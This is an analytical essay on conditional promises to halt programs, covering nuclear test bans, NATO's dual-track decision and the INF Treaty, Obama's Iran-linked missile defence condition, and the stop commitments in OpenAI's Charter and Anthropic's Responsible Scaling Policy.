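The United States and China have taken some steps that might settle the dispute. The United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). U.S. officials have also been raising the suspected tests with China in confidential talks (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits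 to nuclear facilities. The United States was willing to discuss including test sites, according to *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. China still refused any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

The moratorium was still holding in mid-November 2026, but Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, said that testing might resume around the world and that Russia would respond if it did (Moscow 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026)).

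Some members of Congress want to replace the exhausted 1992 clause. In June 2026 Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada, the state that contains the old test site, proposed a new ban in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The president could seek a test only if another country tested after the law took effect or an American weapon had a technical problem. The president would then have to give Congress 180 days' notice and win its approval, including the votes of two thirds of all senators. A foreign test would no longer lift the ban by itself, and 34 senators could keep the ban in place.

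## NATO's 1979 missile decision and the treaty that ended the deployment

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American nuclear missiles in Europe, and offered to negotiate over them before the first one arrived. The deployment began in late 1983. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed the last of the missiles under a treaty that also eliminated the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter.

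### A deployment with an offer attached

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20. The new missile had a range of 5,000 kilometres, carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, and was mobile and easy to hide, as the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* recounts. NATO had no land-based missile in Europe with a similar range. West European governments worried that an American president would not fire intercontinental missiles to defend them, because the Soviet Union could answer by destroying American cities. Missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory were supposed to make an American response more believable.

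NATO's ministers agreed in Brussels on 12 December 1979 to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with one warhead. They also agreed to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the lower total. Meanwhile, the United States would propose talks aimed at equal, verifiable limits on both sides' long-range missiles in Europe.

NATO's 1979 decision became known as the dual-track decision, and its exit condition was cautiously worded. Success in the talks could "modify the scale" of what the alliance needed, and ministers would examine those needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations" (NATO, 1979). The ministers did not promise to cancel anything or say how many SS-20s would have to go, which left them to judge whether the results were good enough. A German history website summarises the communiqué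 more firmly than the text does, as a plan to deploy from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then.

If talks with the Soviet Union produced nothing, NATO would begin deploying the missiles in December 1983, so the Soviets could not stop the deployment by refusing to negotiate. They tried at first, demanding that NATO revoke its decision before any talks. By July 1980 they had dropped that demand, and preliminary talks opened in Geneva that autumn.

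### From the zero offer to the treaty

On 18 November 1981 President Reagan replaced the vague condition of "concrete results" with a clear target of zero missiles. The United States would give up its Pershing IIs and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. The offer was lopsided, because Moscow would have to scrap missiles already in place in exchange for Washington cancelling ones it had not yet deployed. Some American officials expected Moscow to refuse.

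The Soviet Union refused and proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft on each side. It counted British and French weapons towards the Western total and opposed any new American missiles in Europe. The United States would not bargain over its allies' forces. Washington later suggested equal numbers above zero as an interim step, but the two sides did not agree on that either.

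On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day, and no talks took place in 1984. American missiles went into West Germany, Italy and Britain as planned.

In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to resume talks, linking them to negotiations on intercontinental missiles and space weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March, the month the talks reopened. A year later he proposed eliminating all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan agreed to limit each side to 100 warheads worldwide, with none in Europe, but the summit broke down over Reagan's plans for missile defence in space. On 28 February 1987 the Soviet Union said it would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whatever happened in the other talks.

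In April Gorbachev suggested extending the deal to missiles with shorter ranges, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban on both kinds. One obstacle was West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American-owned warheads. The United States refused to include an ally's missiles in a two-country treaty. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them if the superpowers scrapped all of theirs. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, agreement was possible only after that pledge. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987.

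### What each side gave up

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Neither side could build or test new ones. Each side had to destroy its shorter-range missiles within 18 months of the treaty's entry into force in June 1988, and its longer-range ones within three years. After 29 months, each side's remaining longer-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads in total. The Soviet Union started with far more, so it had to cut faster.

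The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the final count.

| American missiles | Destroyed | Soviet missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 234 | SS-20 | 654 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 |
| Pershing IA | 169 | SS-12 and SS-23 | 957 |
| | | SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |
| **Total** | **846** | **Total** | **1,846** |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both gave up modern weapons they had only recently paid for. Equal outcomes also made the treaty easier to defend, at least in Washington, than equal cuts would have.

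Both sides could accept losing the banned missiles because the treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and both kept thousands of longer-range warheads that could hit many of the same targets. Similarly, the 1963 test ban had been easier to accept because it still allowed underground testing.

Each government handed over a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and updated it every six months. Inspectors then had 90 days to check the declared facilities, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union. They also watched the destruction of missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Up to 30 inspectors could also live beside one former missile plant on each side, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and monitor what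 came out.

American teams carried out 851 inspections over the 13 years, and Soviet and successor-state teams carried out 540. The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no end date.

### Inspection without exposure

Inspections on this scale were new. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals seldom agree to them. Inspectors who can find a banned missile can also learn how to attack the base they are searching. Governments therefore usually refuse to let inspectors go everywhere, even though full access could remove a rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races. Inspection has to be thorough enough to reassure one side without making the other vulnerable.

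Their model has one state that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches it. An attempt costs the first state *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. The weapon would be worth *G* to the state that built it, and *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for keeping the deal. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the deal if

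[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the reward that would then be lost. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. If *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 40, the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 22 per cent in each period. If the weapon is more valuable, with *G* at 55, the chance must be at least 39 per cent.

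Better inspection raises *τ*, but it also gives the watching state information that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, that state would gain more from using the information than from keeping the deal. If that point came at a 30 per cent chance of detection, the two states could agree to ban the first weapon but not the second.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programs but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. By contrast, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them.

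The SS-20 was hard to monitor because satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could lose track of mobile launchers. In the first round of talks the United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the idea either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants working on stealth technology and radar.

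In 1986 American negotiators began to narrow their proposal. Instead of open access to every missile plant, they asked for permanent monitoring at one, in Votkinsk. That plant was allowed to make another missile with a stage that looked like part of the SS-20, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. The American solution was a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both governments knew some cheating might still go unnoticed but judged the risk small enough to accept.

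A few hidden missiles would also have mattered less than the negotiations might suggest. In the model's terms, *G* was fairly low, because each side had so many other nuclear weapons. According to a remark at the top of one post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, even a secret deployment of a hundred SS-20s would have had little military effect. Banning the missiles outright also made violations easier to prove, because inspectors who found a single SS-20 after 1991 would not have had to work out whether it exceeded a limit.

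Coe and Vaynman's account is persuasive on how the inspections became acceptable, but less so on why Moscow changed its mind. They cite memoirs and Politburo records showing that Soviet leaders came to think their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders may have been right, but leaders who already wanted a treaty had a reason to reach that conclusion. The trade-off in the model depends on how dangerous each side believes inspection is, and that belief can change with a government's aims.

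### Why Moscow agreed

NATO's supporters argue that deployment forced the Soviet Union to give way. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* goes further, calling the decision the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union's status as a superpower, because its leaders could neither give up their missiles nor win a technological race. The order of events is some evidence for the first claim, since Moscow rejected the zero offer before the American missiles arrived and accepted a broader version four years after. The Pershing II also worried Soviet commanders because it could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes.

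Deployment immediately led the Soviet Union to walk out of the talks. Soviet leaders returned before Gorbachev took over, which suggests that the missiles put some pressure on them. But they still did not offer to give up all their SS-20s. In late 1985 the Soviet Union was asking to keep as many SS-20 warheads as there were warheads on American, British and French systems combined.

Gorbachev made the large concessions in 1986 and 1987. He dropped the demand to count British and French weapons, separated the missile talks from the dispute over space weapons, and accepted inspectors on Soviet soil. He also offered to scrap shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had far more. Pressure from the Pershing IIs can hardly explain all of these concessions. His nuclear test moratorium in the same years also showed that he was willing to take steps the United States did not match. He wanted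 to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and the missile treaty served both aims.

The peace movement's influence is easiest to see in the zero offer. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, less than six weeks before Reagan's speech. West Germany's government, which faced strong opposition to the missiles within its own ranks, had urged Washington to propose zero. An offer to deploy nothing was a good answer to protesters, whether or not the Soviet Union accepted it. The protesters did not prevent deployment in 1983, but they had helped commit the United States to a position it could not easily abandon. When Gorbachev accepted zero, some Western officials, including NATO's commander, General Bernard Rogers, disliked the result, but by then Reagan had been asking for it for more than five years.

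Gorbachev's aims probably explain the timing better than anything else. It is harder to say whether he would have scrapped the SS-20s if NATO had deployed nothing. Without the American missiles, the United States would have had less to trade, and Gorbachev would have had less to show his generals in return. But his predecessors faced the same missiles and did not make the deal, so the case is weak evidence that building a weapon will by itself make a rival negotiate its removal.

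### The treaty's collapse

The treaty outlived the Soviet Union, and Russia and three other successor states took an active part in the inspections, which ended in 2001. By 2007 Russian officials were openly questioning the treaty's future. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as 500 kilometres, and there were no longer any inspections that might have helped to settle the matter.

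Russia alleged in turn that launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire banned cruise missiles. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked. In February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

President Putin then offered not to deploy such missiles in any region until "U.S.-made" ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer almost at once because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729 (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). In October 2020 Putin suggested that each side inspect the sites that worried it, with NATO checking Russia's Kaliningrad region and Russia checking the missile defence launchers. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits and transparency,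 but it left the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe its moratorium. It cited American launchers used in exercises in the Philippines and Australia, and plans to station missiles in Germany in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia ends nuclear missile moratorium, blaming US moves in Europe* (2025). By then Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine and put it into serial production. In December 2025 Ukraine's president said Russia had almost finished moving the system to Belarus.

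The planned American deployment in Germany never happened. In 2024 the two governments had agreed to station conventionally armed Tomahawk cruise missiles there for a limited time. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called the plan a "temporary bridge" until Europeans had built their own missiles. The Trump administration effectively shelved it in May 2026, according to Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz blamed depleted American stocks, while ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) covered a report that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. Russia had given up its moratorium partly because of the planned deployment.

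Germany has since agreed to buy Tomahawks and station them on its own territory, Merz announced on 9 July (ABC News, *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says*, 2026). The missiles have a range of about 1,600 kilometres, so the old treaty would have banned the United States from basing them on land. Germany is also developing longer-range weapons with Britain and other European countries. In May a German official would not say whether the joint European program would produce anything before 2030. The American missiles were supposed to leave once European ones were ready, but nobody had set a date.

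## US missile defence in Europe and the promise tied to Iran

In 2009 President Obama tied an American missile defence system in Europe to Iran's behaviour. The system consisted of radars and interceptors, which are missiles built to destroy other missiles in flight. He set no numerical condition and made no provision for inspectors. By contrast, in 1987 the United States had agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles in return for a counted number of Soviet ones, with inspectors to check. Russia, rather than Iran, later tried to hold the United States to Obama's words.

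### The Prague condition

Obama inherited George W. Bush's plan to put ten interceptors in Poland and a large radar in the Czech Republic. The United States had signed agreements with both countries, but neither agreement had been ratified when Bush left office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe* notes. Russia objected that the plan threatened its nuclear deterrent.

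In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, delivered on 5 April 2009, Obama (2009) said that "Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile activity poses a real threat". He said the United States would go ahead with a cost-effective and proven missile defence system as long as the threat from Iran lasted. If the threat were "eliminated", "the driving force for missile defense construction in Europe will be removed".

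Obama did not explain how anyone would measure the threat or who would decide that it had gone. He also did not quite promise to stop building, because a government that loses its main reason for a program can still find another. A version of the speech published by the Arms Control Association leaves more room for this by referring to the driving force "at this time", but the official transcript does not include those words.

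Five months later Obama cancelled the Bush plan and announced a four-phase replacement, the European Phased Adaptive Approach. The White House's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (2009) gave two reasons. Intelligence agencies now thought Iran's short- and medium-range missiles were developing faster than expected and its intercontinental ones more slowly. Interceptors had also improved, especially the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), which Navy ships already carried.

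| Phase | Planned for | Main addition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2011 | Existing SM-3s on ships, and a forward radar | NATO declared an interim capability in May 2012 |
| Two | 2015 | Better SM-3s at sea and in Romania | Romanian site operational in May 2016 |
| Three | 2018 | Longer-range SM-3s, including in Poland | NATO leaders welcomed delivery of the Polish site in July 2024 |
| Four | 2020 | A new SM-3 for use against possible intercontinental missiles | Cancelled in March 2013 |

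The plan's designers allowed that changes in the threat could alter "the details or timing of later phases", but they expected the threat to grow. They also treated Iran's missiles as a separate problem from its nuclear program. Nothing could replace Iranian compliance on the nuclear issue, according to the fact sheet, but the interceptors would deal with the missiles.

### Warheads or missiles

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear program and accept international inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, raised missile defence the same day. In *Lavrov*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he recalls Obama saying in Prague that Europe would not need the system once the Iranian nuclear issue was solved. He said Russia had reminded the Americans of this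 and expected a reaction.

A few weeks later Lavrov said that Obama had not been telling the truth in 2009. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no reason to continue the program, let alone so quickly. Ryabkov ruled out the possibility that medium-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads would be used against Europe, and concluded that Washington was "artificially stitching arguments together" to defend a decision it had made for other reasons. The Moscow Times' *Russia Calls on U.S. to Drop Missile Shield Plans* reported both these remarks and the American reply. William Stevens, a spokesman for the US embassy in Moscow, said that Obama had mentioned ballistic missiles as well as nuclear activity, and that the agreement did not remove the missiles. He said the United States and its allies would defend themselves for as long as Iran kept developing and deploying them.

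In April, when negotiators had only a framework for the agreement, a NATO spokesperson said that more than 30 countries had ballistic missile technology or were acquiring it, and that the framework did "not change that fact".

On the wording alone, the American case is stronger. Obama had named missiles as well as nuclear activity and praised the Czechs and Poles for agreeing to host a defence "against these missiles". Lavrov's paraphrase left the missiles out. The agreement also limited Iran's nuclear program without eliminating it. UN restrictions on Iran's missile program were to last only eight more years, and in October 2015 Iran tested a new precision-guided missile. American officials thought the test had breached a UN resolution, but it did not violate the nuclear agreement, as a State Department spokesman explained in *State Department Spokesman Mark Toner's Comments on Iranian Ballistic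 Missile Test (Excerpts)* (Iran Watch, 2015).

Russia has a better argument from the rest of the speech. Obama made his remark in a passage about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, just after offering Iran a choice between inspected nuclear energy and growing isolation. He did not ask Iran to give up any missiles. A listener could reasonably have concluded that he wanted a nuclear settlement in exchange.

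Some American analysts also agreed with Russia that the need for the interceptors depended mostly on whether Iran could put nuclear warheads on its missiles. Lavrov had argued in 2013, after an interim deal with Iran, that the interceptors would become unnecessary. Brookings' *Would an Iran Deal Obviate Missile Defense in Europe* replied that it was too early to say, but accepted much of his reasoning. It said that Iranian missiles with conventional warheads would be "of far less concern" to NATO if the nuclear program were reliably limited, and that the case for the Romanian and Polish sites would be weaker the longer Iran needed to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Nuclear Deal Creates Opportunity for Adapting Missile Defenses* called Iran's missiles a tactical problem rather than a strategic one, since the agreement would keep nuclear warheads off them for many years.

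The nuclear agreement removed much of the danger that had made the system seem worth building, but it did not meet Obama's condition as he had worded it. The United States could have acknowledged the reduced danger by slowing down or shrinking the third phase. Instead it considered only whether the condition had been met, and it had not been, because Iran still had missiles. The nuclear talks did not cover missiles, so they could never have met the condition.

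The missile half of the condition was already in the speech and the fact sheet, but it became more important in 2015. While it seemed possible that Iran was close to a bomb, its nuclear work and its missiles were treated as a single danger, and nobody had to say which of them justified the interceptors. After the agreement dealt with the nuclear work separately, the missiles were enough to justify the interceptors on their own.

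NATO's answer went much further, because it would have applied even if Iran had scrapped all its missiles. But by 2015 the program also belonged to the alliance, which had never adopted Obama's condition linking the program to Iran. Its leaders had ordered a study of defences against "the full range" of missile threats in 2002, according to the timeline in NATO's *Ballistic missile defence*, and in 2010 they made the American plan part of a wider alliance system.

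### Reasons that had little to do with Iran

Brookings thought that neither Poland nor Romania was worried about an Iranian attack. They wanted the small American detachments that would operate the interceptors, because American troops on their soil made it more likely that the United States would defend them against Russia. An agreement with Iran could not provide that. If Washington cancelled the sites, Brookings expected both countries to ask for something else, perhaps Patriot air defence batteries. It added that Russia might like those even less, since the SM-3 interceptors were too slow to stop its long-range missiles, while Patriots would be a credible defence against its aircraft.

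*European Missile Defense after Ukraine and the Iran Deal*, published in July 2015 by the Washington think tank CSIS, made the case for continuing more bluntly. It argued that the United States had already disappointed its allies by cancelling parts of its plans in 2009 and 2013, and that doing so again would damage its credibility. It also argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had, if anything, increased Europe's need for missile defence. The credibility argument would count against ending the program at any time and for any reason, even if the Iranian threat disappeared completely, so a government that accepts it has in practice withdrawn its exit condition.

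Officially, the system had nothing to do with Russia. NATO said in 2015 that "geography and physics" prevented interceptors in Romania or Poland from shooting down Russian intercontinental missiles, because the interceptors were too few, too limited, and too far south or too close to Russia. This was a good answer to the claim that the sites threatened Russia's deterrent, but it did not address Ryabkov's suspicion that the United States had other reasons for building them. He was partly right in the case of the host countries, which did have other reasons for hosting the sites.

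The Romanian site opened in May 2016, four months after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first obligations under the agreement. The Polish site opened eight years later, about six years behind schedule. By then, what the agreement had changed was largely moot, because President Trump had withdrawn the United States from it in 2018 and Iran had then exceeded its limits.

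### The phase that did end

The United States ended the fourth phase in March 2013, more than two years before the Iran agreement. Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel said that cuts by Congress had already delayed the new interceptor until at least 2022, and that the country could protect itself sooner by moving the money to other work, including 14 more interceptors of an existing type in Alaska. The Arms Control Association's *The European Phased Adaptive Approach at a Glance* notes that these would bring the US total to 44. They would also help against North Korea, which had tested a nuclear device that February.

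The United States cancelled the fourth phase without claiming that Iran had become less dangerous. The phase was meant to protect the American homeland against a long-range missile that Iran did not yet have, and Hagel had found another way to do that. It was also the phase Russia disliked most, because its faster interceptor might have had some chance against Russian intercontinental missiles. American officials denied that the cancellation was a concession. Despite the cancellation, Russia suspended its missile defence talks with NATO later that year.

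A new intelligence assessment of Iran helped end the Bush plan in 2009, which shows that a finding about a threat can help stop a project. But the assessment came at the same time as a cheaper, more flexible system that the Pentagon preferred. In 2015 there was no such replacement to make it easy to give up the sites in Romania and Poland.

### Conditions that would have been harder to reinterpret

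Obama could have tied construction to the nuclear program alone, for example by saying that the United States would build no new sites while the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, certified that Iran was keeping to agreed limits on enriched uranium. An outside body would then have judged compliance using amounts it could measure. Under this wording, work on the Polish site would have had to stop in January 2016. The United States would have accepted a gap in its defences against conventional missiles and made its plans depend on an agency it did not control. It would also have needed a rule for what happened if the agreement collapsed, especially if an American president withdrew from it.

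A limit on range would have dealt with the missiles directly. In 2013, according to Brookings, Iran's deployed missiles could reach about 1,600 kilometres, far enough to hit Turkey, and it had tested one with a range of 2,200 kilometres that could have reached south-eastern Europe. Obama could have offered to halt construction for as long as Iran neither tested nor deployed a missile with a range above 2,000 kilometres. Satellites and radars can observe flight tests, so Iran would have struggled to hide a test that broke the limit, though a missile's range also depends on the weight of its warhead. Iran later adopted a 2,000-kilometre limit itself, and might well have accepted the offer. But the missiles it was allowed to keep could still have hit Turkey, a NATO member that borders Iran. The United States could have reduced that problem by keeping its ships in the Mediterranean, since Obama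 had spoken only of "construction".

The least disruptive change would have been for Congress to make the money for each phase lapse unless the president published a finding that Iran's programs still justified that phase. The president could still have approved every phase, but in 2015 he would have had to say whether the Polish site was meant to defend against nuclear missiles, defend against conventional ones or reassure Poland. Host governments would have disliked the uncertainty, and members of Congress could have demanded favours in exchange for releasing the money.

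For each of these conditions, the United States would also have needed to state plainly what it would do once the condition was met. "We will not build the site in Poland" is much harder to reinterpret than a remark about a driving force. Such a commitment would have limited Obama's options and probably required a substitute deployment to satisfy Warsaw. In April 2009 he was starting arms talks with Russia, seeking talks with Iran and speaking in a country that had agreed to host part of the Bush plan. He probably chose a vague condition because it let him offer something to all three countries.

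### The system in 2026

NATO now describes missile defence as a permanent activity. It says it aims to protect all its European territory, people and forces from the spread of ballistic missiles, with Iran as the main example. The command centre is in Germany, a radar is in Turkey, and American ships based in Spain support the sites in Romania and Poland. In 2024, NATO leaders declared an "enhanced" capability, one step short of their goal of full coverage.

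The system was first used against Iranian missiles after the United States went to war with Iran in late February 2026. NATO forces in the eastern Mediterranean intercepted missiles heading for Turkey on 4, 9 and 13 March and again later that month, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO reaffirms readiness after Iran strike toward Türkiye*. The attacks showed that Ryabkov had been wrong to dismiss conventional missiles as a danger to NATO countries. They are weaker evidence that the United States was right to continue building in 2015, since they came during a war that followed the collapse of the nuclear agreement. Daily Sabah also credits the interceptions to forces in the Mediterranean, not to the two land sites that Russia had wanted cancelled.

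The threat has since moved closer to what planners described in 2009. *Iran threatens US bases in Europe if Washington resumes war* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that Iran recently said it had lifted its own limit on missile range. On 12 November a senior Iranian official threatened any base "from West Asia to Europe" that took part in another American attack. *Putin once laughed at Iran's missile threat to Europe* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a 2012 interview in which Putin chuckled at the idea, and quotes analysts who say Russia is now helping Iran with satellite images, drone technology and targeting.

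Russia has also become part of the justification for air and missile defence more broadly. When NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, introduced new projects in July 2026, she cited Russian drones and aircraft in allied airspace alongside the Iranian missiles. In 2013 Brookings argued that the European interceptors had no Russian targets, because they were built to stop medium- and intermediate-range missiles and Russia had given those up by treaty. The treaty has since ended, so that argument no longer holds. If Iran disarmed now, NATO would have a more obvious reason to keep the sites than it had in 2015.

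In March 2026 NATO's top commander in Europe put the alliance's missile defences on heightened alert and set a new exit condition. NATO says the alert will last until the threat from Iran's attacks across the region "subsides".

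## Promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published conditions under which they would stop work on their most capable models. Each company chose its own condition and judges whether it applies. Each can also edit its promise, which is posted on its own website. Obama, by contrast, could not edit his speech on Iran after giving it, though he had kept his options open by speaking vaguely.

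### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit research lab. The lab aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of this work might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

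Governments usually promise to end a program once a rival becomes less dangerous, but OpenAI promised to end its own effort if a rival it trusted was about to build AGI. That rival would still build AGI, with OpenAI's help and one fewer competitor to race against. A third developer could keep up the pressure, since only OpenAI had made such a promise.

Whether the clause is triggered depends heavily on who makes the forecast. An estimate that the rival has a steady 3 per cent chance of success each month gives 52 per cent over two years, which would trigger the clause, while an estimate of 2 per cent a month gives 38 per cent, which would not. OpenAI did not say whose forecast would count, or who would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious. The clause also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so OpenAI could keep going in a close race. Without an agreement,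 the competition continues by default. OpenAI also writes in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" to have any influence on how AGI affects society, which gives it a reason to keep competing.

By March 2026 critics were arguing that the condition had been met. That would require AGI to be more likely than not within two years, and a rival that took safety seriously to be ahead of OpenAI. The timing is the easiest part to defend. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), by lawyers who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, cites a recent interview in which chief executive Sam Altman said he expected to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. But he was talking about a system inside OpenAI, which hardly suggests that a rival would get there first. Anthropic was an obvious candidate for the safety-conscious rival, though it had just withdrawn its own promise to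 pause. Since the Charter gives nobody else a say, OpenAI could reject the critics' argument on either ground.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles to guide OpenAI but omits the promise to assist a rival. The closest it comes is that Altman expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say what would trigger this or mention helping a competitor to finish first. He promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain the omission.

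The clause is still in the Charter, which OpenAI did not replace when it published the new principles. The blogger caput, in *Their principles*, read the omission as the end of the promise and wrote that OpenAI had once "promised to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome", which is a good description of the clause.

### What the Charter still requires

OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep the Charter on its website. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by its non-profit parent. A PBC is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on terms set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). One term is that the corporation will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

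It is unclear how much this obliges OpenAI to do. Not For Private Gain reads it as a duty to adopt the Charter's principles, including the promise to assist a rival. On a narrower reading, OpenAI only has to publish the document. The wording that the corporation "will use" the principles gives some support to the broader reading, as does the attorney general's reliance on OpenAI's representations when he agreed not to object. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

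The memorandum does not clearly protect the Charter from amendment. OpenAI's non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, a reduction of its rights over the corporation, or a move out of California. That list does not include changes to the Charter. OpenAI could argue that publishing an amended version would be enough, and the attorney general could answer that he had relied on the version posted in 2025.

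In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, but OpenAI had not explained how it would keep the promise. Not For Private Gain notes that the company has given little public sign of how it regards the obligation, and calls for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to confirm that the promise stands and explain how the company would carry it out.

OpenAI once had another promise tied to AGI, and its history shows what can happen when someone has a financial stake in the trigger. Under a deal with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the terms changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In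 October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interprets as the end of the clause.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a measurable trigger and then an outside judge before they gave up on the idea. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change their deal, but nobody else has to consent if it changes the promise in its Charter, because the rival that would benefit has never been named.

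### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided dangerous capabilities into levels and set out the safeguards each required, such as protection against theft of the model. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The basic promise did not depend on what competitors did, and a pause would end once the safeguards were ready.

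Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" expanding its AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI could help with defence. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. If it did so, it would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

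The second exception required only a less careful competitor, rather than both a reckless actor and an approaching disaster as the first did. Several companies were racing to build similar models, so one of them was quite likely to be less careful.

Anthropic also changed other parts of the policy. In the first year it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to Anthropic (2026). It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that a short deadline led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it decided that its current security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, because the threats it was most worried about did not depend on them. Both explanations are reasonable, but an outsider has trouble telling whether Anthropic changed a rule because it was badly written or because it had become inconvenient.

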